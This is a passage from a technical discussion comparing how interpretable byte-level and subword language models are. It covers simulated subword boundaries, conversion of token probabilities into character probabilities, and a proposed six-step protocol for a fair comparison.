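The Turkish result is surprising if bytes help most where suffixes are regular. But when a Turkish word has several suffixes, the last letter may be a poor place to look for grammatical information, and an average over the word may be no better. The two models also differ in more than their units. They had the same training data and objective, but ByT5 has three times as many layers in its encoder as in its decoder, and mT5 does not. Dang and colleagues also found that grammatical information was available in earlier layers of mT5, and that ByT5 caught up in later layers.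 Comparing the models at a fixed layer number would therefore have favoured mT5.

### Simulated subwords and converted outputs

Gigant and colleagues separated some of these differences by giving a byte model one feature of subword models at a time. They found that reading speed and subword boundaries mattered most. Differences in vocabulary or sequence length could not explain this result, because they compared byte models with the same basic architecture.

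They also tested two features related to how a model organises text. One gave all the bytes in a subword the same position number, so that attention measured distances in subwords. This helped while it was in place, but most of the benefit disappeared when they removed it. The other made the model predict the entire next subword from the last byte of the current one, which was a worse training objective than predicting the next byte.

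To test interpretability with the same method, a researcher could train two byte models that differ only in whether the input marks the start of each subword, then apply the same probes and interventions to both. If words became easier to find in the marked model, the boundaries would be the cause. Gigant and colleagues measured only prediction loss, and they applied most of their changes for just the first 50,000 training steps. The method also can't show what happens when a network receives a whole word as one vector, because a byte model with subword boundaries still has a separate hidden state for every byte.

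Another approach converts a subword model's token probabilities into character probabilities, without retraining the model. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* gives algorithms for this. As a simplified example, suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with *Paris* at 60%, *Prague* at 10% and *London* at 30%. The first letter is then *P* with probability 70% and *L* with 30%. Given *P*, the next letter is *a* with probability 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%, and *r* with about 14%. The real algorithms also have to account for the many ways of splitting each string into tokens.

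With converted outputs, a researcher can run the same test on both kinds of model, such as measuring how much deleting "France" lowers the probability of *P*. The researcher could also apply the conversion to the logit lens by adding up, at each layer, the scores of all tokens that begin with the same letter. This would show at what depth each model starts to favour *P*, but the subword lens would no longer distinguish *Paris* from *Prague*.

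Going the other way, from bytes to tokens, is harder. The probability that a byte model outputs *Paris* is the product of the probabilities of its five letters, but each letter after the first requires another run of the network, so the probability can't be computed from a single hidden state. Neither conversion changes the model's internal computation. A subword model with converted outputs still takes tokens as input, has one hidden state per token, and has to recover spelling from its embeddings.

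### A protocol for a fair comparison

Researchers have already trained both kinds of model at about one billion parameters, so a comparison that accounts for these problems is feasible at that size. It could work as follows.

1. *Train the models on the same documents in the same order.* Start with a subword model of one billion parameters. Match it with a byte model of the same size and another of about 220 million parameters, which needs roughly the same computation to read the same text (1 billion ÷ 4.56). Add a morpheme model with a reversible tokenizer, and match it in both ways too. Give every model the same training aids, and train each one several times from different starting weights. Include Turkish as well as English.

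2. *Choose tasks that have a known structure.* Suitable tasks include choosing the verb after "The keys to the cabinet", judging words such as "unhappiness", and adding two numbers. Use only questions that all the models answer correctly with similar confidence, so that differences in ability don't pass for differences in clarity. Report bits per byte as well, but don't use it to match the models.

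3. *Score explanations over the same spans of text.* Have linguists mark the words and morphemes before anyone runs a model. Group the units into these spans before computing attribution scores. Then delete the highest-scoring spans and measure how much the probability of the same answer falls, adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens or bytes. If a token crosses a morpheme boundary, as *antic* does in *anticlinal*, record that the subword model allows no explanation at that level, and repeat the test with whole words.

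4. *Give the tools equal budgets.* For probes, try both the last unit and the average, and choose between them on separate data for each model. Compare the best layer of each model, chosen in the same way. Train the autoencoders on the same text and allow them the same number of active features per passage. For example, 59 features per token corresponds to about 13 per byte.

5. *Test the explanations with interventions.* Develop each explanation on half of the examples and write down what it predicts for the other half. Count how many components and connections the explanation needs to account for a given share of the model's behaviour, and compare the result with the same number of randomly chosen components, as Quirke and colleagues did for addition.

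6. *Repeat the analysis on networks with random weights.* Belinkov and colleagues found that a probe could extract some grammatical information from an untrained network, and bits per byte shows that untrained models with different units need not tie. If the byte model already scores higher before training, the measure itself favours bytes. Report the scores both with and without subtracting this baseline, since the two versions answer different questions.

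Interpretability also depends on whether people can understand a model, so the last test should involve readers. Each reader could receive an explanation of one model, without knowing how the others work, and use it to predict that model's answers to new questions. The readers' accuracy and speed would show whether letters or morphemes help them understand the model.

Comparing the models at both equal size and equal compute makes the results easier to interpret. If byte models are more interpretable only at equal size, their extra computation is a likely reason. If they are more interpretable only at equal compute, the reason may be that they are smaller. If they are more interpretable in both comparisons, and the untrained networks show no such difference, that would be good evidence that the units themselves are the cause.
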